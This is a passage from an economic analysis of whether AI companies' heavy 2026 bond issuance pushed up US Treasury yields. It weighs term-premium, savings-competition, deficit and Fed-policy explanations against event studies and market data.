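AI investment could also raise rates by competing for savings. If companies want to invest more and households don't save more, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, have to rise until someone else borrows less or saves more. Economists call this a rise in the neutral rate, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. A company can have this effect without borrowing, because if it spends $10 billion of its own cash on a data center, it can no longer lend that money to anyone else. Chang Shu, Bloomberg's chief economist for Asia-Pacific, told the Chinese business news service Yicai in September that the world was moving from excess saving to excess investment, led by AI and defense.

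The blog post *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) rejects the idea of a fixed pool of savings, because banks create new deposits when they lend. Banks do create money this way, but they can't create electricians, chips or power stations. The post leaves open whether the AI boom is competing for such resources. If few of them are idle, companies that build data centers have to outbid other users for them.

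The bidding leads to the third possible effect. It raises prices, and the Fed may respond by raising its policy rate.

| Effect of AI spending | What should rise | Maturities most affected |
|---|---|---|
| More long bonds to hold | Term premium, and with it real yields | Long |
| More competition for savings | Real yields, because investors expect higher short rates for many years | All |
| More demand and inflation | Breakeven inflation and the expected Fed rate | Short |

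Government deficits also increase the supply of long-term bonds and use up savings, so they raise the same components of a yield as AI debt does. Those components can help separate the effect of AI debt from that of an oil shock, but much less from that of deficits.

### How much interest-rate risk the companies added

Wall Street forecasters expected companies to issue about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* (February 2026), De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculated that those bonds could carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of the risk in the Treasury's own sales. In June Ramaswamy put the share at roughly 15%, according to *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), a Reuters report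 carried by BNN Bloomberg.

Other comparisons give larger fractions. In the first three quarters of 2026, the five hyperscalers' dollar bond sales equaled about a fifth of Treasury sales, counting only Treasuries of ten years or longer. Hyperscalers also accounted for about half of the year's increase in the gross supply of interest-rate risk, according to Financial Times figures that ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS cites. But a small seller can account for half of an increase. If the Treasury's supply grew from 100 to 104 and the hyperscalers' from 4 to 8, the hyperscalers would supply half of the increase but only 7% of the new total. The Financial Times concluded that the hyperscalers hadn't sold enough to explain the rise in Treasury yields.

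Bond sales don't capture all the interest-rate risk that AI borrowing adds to the market. Private lenders usually charge floating rates, and a data center owner who wants a fixed rate can arrange a swap, paying a bank a fixed rate and receiving a floating one. Someone in the market then has to take on the long-term interest-rate risk, much as if the owner had sold a long-term bond. Market participants told De Vere and colleagues that such swaps might have added as much of this risk as $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

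Other companies, however, sold fewer long bonds. Lotfi Karoui of the bond manager PIMCO calculated that hyperscalers accounted for more than 30% of the 30-year investment-grade dollar bonds sold by late May. He wrote in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* that 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of other companies' bond sales, the lowest share in several years. The average duration of the main US bond indexes was also well below its post-pandemic peak.

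That offset is weaker if the companies that hold back are banks. Banks prefer to pay floating rates, so they usually swap the fixed rate on their bonds for a floating one, which leaves the market with little extra interest-rate risk. If a 30-year Amazon bond replaces a bank's bond, total corporate debt stays the same but investors have more of that risk to absorb.

De Vere and colleagues also proposed a way to tell AI debt from government debt. Heavy Treasury sales should push Treasury yields up relative to the fixed rates on swaps, while data center owners' swaps should push swap rates up relative to Treasury yields. Both kinds of debt should raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year yields. They found that the gap between 30-year and 10-year Treasury yields had become more sensitive to the term premium. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to it on two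 of three measures, as they would expect if some of the new supply came from AI financing. The evidence is indirect and predates the war.

### What happened on the days of bond sales

More direct evidence comes from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Dora Xia studied how US markets moved on days when the five hyperscalers announced bonds. They used 14 new bond issues between January 2023 and October 2026, leaving out two exchanges of old Microsoft bonds for new ones and two announcements made on the same days as major economic data releases.

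The daily change in the ten-year Treasury yield was on average about 3.8 basis points higher on days when a hyperscaler announced bonds than on other days. The difference was 3.1 basis points for the real yield and 2.5 for the term premium. The differences for breakeven inflation and expected short-term rates weren't statistically significant.

The 3.1 and the 2.5 overlap because they come from two ways of dividing the same 3.8. It can be split into 3.1 for the real yield and about 0.7 for breakeven inflation, or into 2.5 for the term premium and about 1.3 for expected short rates.

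Lu and Xia concluded that AI borrowing raised yields both by increasing the supply of long-term bonds and by signaling more investment. Their evidence for the supply effect is stronger. If the signal of more investment had led investors to expect a higher neutral rate, they should also have expected higher short-term rates for years, but the change in those expectations was too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in the term premium, the extra yield investors require to hold long-term bonds, could account for most of the rise in real yields.

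They found little sign that AI borrowing raised yields through inflation and Fed policy. But announcement days are a poor test of that, because if data centers are making electricity or memory chips expensive, investors will learn this from price statistics rather than a bond prospectus.

If none of the effects faded, 14 sales at 3.8 basis points each would add up to about 53 basis points, roughly half of the 108 that the ten-year yield gained between the eve of the war and December 4. Some of those sales may have come before 2026, however, and the study doesn't show that the effects lasted. The AMRO economists cited BIS research suggesting that the effect of a sale is short-lived. If each effect wears off within a couple of weeks, the lasting total is close to zero however many bonds the companies sell.

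Hedging is one reason to expect a short-lived effect. A bank that has sold a company a rate lock can protect itself by selling Treasuries, then buy them back when the company prices its bond. Some investors who buy the new bond also sell a Treasury of the same maturity to bet only on the company's credit spread. Both kinds of sale can raise Treasury yields for a while, but neither reduces the amount of long-term saving in the economy.

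The true effect could also be larger than 3.8, because investors often see a big sale coming and yields may rise before the announcement. Yields barely moved on settlement days, when buyers pay for their bonds, which is consistent with the market having adjusted in advance.

The 3.8-basis-point average comes from only 14 days, so chance could have shifted it a lot. If the ten-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day, the margin of error is about 3 basis points in either direction, and the true effect could be anywhere from less than 1 basis point to about 7. A single day on which yields rose by 15 basis points for some other reason would add more than 1 basis point to the average.

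Companies also choose which days to sell bonds. In March Amazon waited a day for markets to calm after oil prices jumped. When investors become less nervous, they tend to sell Treasuries and buy shares and corporate bonds, which raises Treasury yields whether or not a hyperscaler sells bonds. Comparing sale days with all other days would wrongly attribute some of that rise to the bond sales. A fairer comparison would be between each announcement and similarly calm days on which no hyperscaler borrowed.

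### The argument for "reverse crowding out"

A government crowds out businesses when its borrowing raises interest rates and leaves them with less money to invest. In August 2026 the market strategist Ed Yardeni argued that AI companies' borrowing was now crowding out the government, an effect others called "reverse crowding out". Ma (2026) set out Yardeni's reasoning in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt…*.

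By the end of July, companies had sold 27% more investment-grade bonds than in the same months of 2025. That much new debt would normally widen their credit spreads, but spreads had barely widened. Yardeni concluded that Treasury yields had risen instead: "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries." He also pointed to private foreign investors, who bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds over 12 months, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026).

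The argument about spreads is weak. If Treasury yields had risen only because investors expected the Fed to raise rates, corporate yields would have risen with them, and spreads would also have stayed about the same.

Spreads on the hyperscalers' own bonds widened in June and July. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argued that wider spreads should make these bonds compete less with Treasuries, because investors are most likely to swap a Treasury for a company bond that seems nearly as safe. It added that enough AI debt could still raise all yields.

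The figures for foreign purchases cover bonds from every kind of company, not just AI companies. They also exclude purchases by central banks and finance ministries, which had become less willing to buy Treasuries for reasons that may be unrelated to AI borrowing. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments, who believes corporate bonds are competing directly with long Treasuries, told Axios not to expect a "full rotation" from Treasuries to corporate bonds. The corporate market isn't big enough for that, and many institutions have limits on how much credit risk they can take.

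Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because they expect such high returns that they hardly care what interest they pay. Bessent's department has to sell the government's debt, so it suits him to blame someone else for high yields. But if he is right, AI borrowing would push up interest rates more than the same amount of ordinary borrowing. Yields normally stop rising when they have put off enough borrowers. If AI companies aren't put off, yields have to keep rising until home buyers, smaller companies or the government borrow less.

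Data on demand for Treasuries suggest a modest effect. BNY, a bank that holds securities for large investors, reported in *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* that holdings of long Treasuries had softened as the hyperscalers sold record amounts of debt. It said the borrowing "may be modestly affecting" demand. The Swiss bank Julius Baer said Treasury auctions were still going smoothly, according to Pound Sterling Live (2026).

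Lloyds Bank, which Pound Sterling Live also quoted, went further. It found that the extra spread on hyperscalers' longer bonds probably moved ahead of long-term real yields over periods of 20 days or more, and took this as a sign that AI borrowing was influencing government bonds. But one price can move before another without causing the other to move. Investors worried about a glut of all long bonds might demand a higher yield from Amazon first, and only later from the much larger Treasury market.

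### Real yields and the demand for savings

Since the spring, real yields have risen more than inflation expectations have. Jonathan Hill, a strategist at Barclays, told Reuters in June that this was consistent with an AI investment boom, which increases demand for capital now and might lower inflation later by raising productivity. By July 23 the yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasuries was 2.97%, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010, according to Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026).

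A stricter Fed can't easily explain a rise in 30-year rates. If investors expected the policy rate to be a full percentage point higher for three years, its average over 30 years would rise by only 10 basis points. Competition for savings is a better explanation, but it could come from government borrowing as easily as from borrowing for data centers.

Barclays' annual markets study predicted a higher neutral rate because of productivity growth and large capital spending needs, Reuters reported. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, also described an investment boom that raises the neutral rate. But it said AI could also reduce spending, because workers who lose their tasks to AI would consume less and those who gain from it might save more of their income. More saving would push interest rates down.

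Investors' reactions to new AI models count against the idea that AI raises rates. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, thetwocents describes a 2025 paper in which Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary and real Treasury yields fell around 17 releases of frontier models. PIMCO reported that the same tendency has held since 2023. Real yields should rise if better models lead investors to expect faster growth, so the usual interpretation of the fall is that investors became more pessimistic about growth. But a new model is mainly news about the technology, so yields could fall on release days and still rise when companies announce another $100 billion of spending on data centers.

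### Robin Brooks's case for deficits

The economist Robin Brooks thinks long-term yields are high because investors want extra compensation for lending to a government whose debt is growing out of control. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) calls this compensation a fiscal risk premium. Federal debt was $40 trillion by August 2026, and the year's deficit was on track to reach $2 trillion.

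When companies as a group spend and invest more than they earn, they have to draw on other people's savings. Brooks's first argument is that they are nowhere near doing that on the scale of the technology bubble of the early 2000s, whereas the government's borrowing is large by historical standards.

This is good evidence that AI investment was not the main source of competition for savings. It is weaker evidence about the supply of long bonds, because it doesn't account for maturity. In 2025 and 2026, 41% of the bonds hyperscalers sold had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% of a broad US corporate index, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). The federal government also had a budget surplus around 2000, so companies could borrow heavily then without competing with it. Axios made a similar point about the railroad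 boom of the late 1800s, when the US government was reducing its borrowing after the Civil War.

Plante and Richter, also of the Dallas Fed, estimate that long-term interest rates rise by about 3 basis points for each percentage point added to the ratio of government debt to GDP (the Congressional Budget Office uses 2). This rule of thumb allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of borrowing. The table assumes a GDP of $32 trillion and treats company debt as if it were government debt.

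| Borrowing | Amount | Share of GDP | Effect on long-term rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deficit, one year | $2 trillion | 6.3% | 19 basis points |
| AI-related debt in 2026, to August (Goldman Sachs) | $489 billion | 1.5% | 5 basis points |
| Hyperscalers' bonds in 2026, all currencies | $229 billion | 0.7% | 2 basis points |

The estimate of the deficit's effect is too high, because GDP growth during the year holds down the debt-to-GDP ratio. The estimates for AI borrowing may be too low, because AI companies sell unusually long bonds. The deficit's effect is still much larger, but neither effect is close to the rise of more than a percentage point in the ten-year yield since February. Brooks can be right about a rise that large only if investors have become more worried about deficits many years from now, and not just reacted to this year's.

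Yields were also rising in most of the other G7 countries. That is easier to explain by a worldwide problem, such as government debt or expensive oil, than by bonds that a few American companies sold mainly in dollars. But borrowing in one country can raise rates in others because capital moves between them. Tony Rodriguez of Nuveen told Axios that greater demand for capital was raising rates "for everybody globally".

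### The AI sell-off of early November

AI shares fell after the midterm elections in the first week of November, as investors worried about stricter regulation and permitting of data centers. Brooks called the week a perfect "natural experiment". He reasoned that if the AI build-out had been pushing up long-term yields, the prospect of less building should have lowered them.

He measured long-term yields with a "forward" yield, the return that investors can lock in today for lending over ten years, starting ten years from now. It is roughly twice the 20-year yield minus the ten-year yield, so a 20-year yield of 5.3% and a ten-year yield of 5% would give about 5.6%. The forward yield leaves out the next ten years, when the Fed's current decisions matter most. The two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward yield didn't.

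That is some evidence against the idea that a glut of AI bonds was keeping very long yields high. The hyperscalers' 2026 dollar bonds had an average maturity of 16.5 years, so any effect should have been visible in those yields.

But the sell-off was in shares, and Brett Peck, a reader who commented on the post, objected that AI share prices have little to do with the cost of AI debt. He added that competition for long-term money would last as long as the borrowing did. Days earlier, Amazon and Alphabet had told investors they would spend more in 2027, and Alphabet was still selling bonds in November. If investors expected as many AI bonds after the sell-off as before it, they had no reason to accept a lower forward yield.

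The fall in the ten-year yield is also hard to interpret. It could mean that AI investment had been raising that yield, since AMRO found its effect at the ten-year maturity. It could also mean that nervous investors were moving money from shares into shorter Treasuries, as another reader suggested.

Other news that week affected yields too. On Friday, November 6, the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose 5 basis points that day. The strong report could have offset a fall in longer yields caused by the AI news, and the election results could have changed what investors expected of future deficits.

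Brooks also used the jobs report to argue that US growth doesn't depend critically on AI. If AI were a big part of growth, he reasoned, the two-year yield should if anything have risen by less than it usually does after a surprise of that size. It rose by more than he would have expected in that case. Even if he is right, his argument is weak evidence on whether AI bonds compete with Treasuries, and he based it on one day's move in yields.

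Given that week's events, enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to have a large, immediate effect on very long-term bond yields. Years of heavy bond sales could still have a gradual effect.

### March compared with the months since July

Yields rose too quickly in March for deficits or AI debt to be the main cause. The ten-year yield rose 48 basis points in four weeks, and on several days it moved with war news. According to BIS (2026), investors raised their forecasts of central banks' policy rates in the first days of the war, and the gap between long and short yields narrowed slightly. A surge in the supply of long bonds should have widened that gap.

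Amazon's $37 billion sale on March 10 was the only AI bond sale that stood out that month. If it had the average effect found in the AMRO study, it explains about 4 of the 48 basis points. The sale was unusually large, so its effect may have been larger than average.

Karoui calculated that by May 27 the ten-year yield was 51 basis points above its prewar level, with 38 points due to higher expected short rates and 13 to a higher term premium. By his estimate, the supply of AI bonds could hardly have added more than 13 basis points, even if it, rather than the war or deficits, caused the entire rise in the term premium. The Fed's market manager had given the term premium a larger role in March, so the 13-point estimate depends on the model and dates chosen.

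The later rise is harder to divide between expected Fed increases and other causes. The ten-year yield rose from about 4.5% in mid-June to 5.04% on December 4. By then, the Fed had made the one increase that investors had expected in June, and investors expected another 78 basis points. If they thought rates would stay that much higher for three years, the change in expectations added about 23 basis points to the ten-year yield, which leaves about 30 for other causes. If they thought rates would stay that much higher for all ten years, the change accounts for more than the whole rise.

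AI spending may be one reason investors expect the Fed to raise rates, because data centers add to demand when inflation is already high. Warsh referred to the money "pouring into AI-related infrastructure" in his August speech at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the expected increase is due to AI.

| Cause | March 2026 | July to early December 2026 |
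|---|---|---|
| War and oil | The main cause. Yields fell on peace news and rose again when hopes faded | Still important, mostly through past inflation. Oil jumped in July, but expected inflation hardly rose |
| Fed policy | A large part of the rise, mostly in response to the war | Probably the largest cause. The Fed raised its rate and investors expected more increases |
| Deficits | Probably small, since the outlook for deficits can't have changed much in four weeks | Probably part of the rise in long-term real yields, but of uncertain size |
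| AI debt | About 4 of 48 basis points at AMRO's average | About 8 basis points from Amazon's July sale and Alphabet's August sale, if the effects lasted |

Investors may also have pushed up yields in anticipation of the bonds AI companies will sell in 2027. Any such increase would add to the 8 basis points but would not be visible in yields on any announcement day.

The thirty-year Treasury yield rose less than shorter-term yields, which helps limit how much of the rise in interest rates deficits and AI debt can explain. Between March 27 and early December, the two-year yield rose 92 basis points, the ten-year 60 and the thirty-year 41. If too many long bonds had been the main cause, the thirty-year yield should have risen the most. If each yield is treated as a simple average of yearly rates, the rates for years 11 to 30 rose by about 32 basis points, which is the combined effect of deficits,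 AI debt and every other long-term influence. The same rates had already risen about 29 basis points in the first month of the war.

The Treasury Department may have held down the longest yields a little. TwentyFour Asset Management reported that in August, a day after the thirty-year yield passed its May high, the department said it would buy back more long-term debt. The firm thought hyperscalers' borrowing was adding to the pressure on long Treasuries but wasn't its source. It gave more weight to deficits, doubts about the Fed and Japanese investors, who have less need for American bonds now that they can earn enough at home.

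These causes also affect one another. Hill pointed out that higher yields raise the government's interest costs, forcing it to sell more Treasuries, which can push yields up again. On $40 trillion of debt, an extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost up to $400 billion a year, more than the hyperscalers raised from bonds in 2026. Some of the upward pressure on yields that investors attribute in later years to deficits could therefore be a delayed effect of the war.
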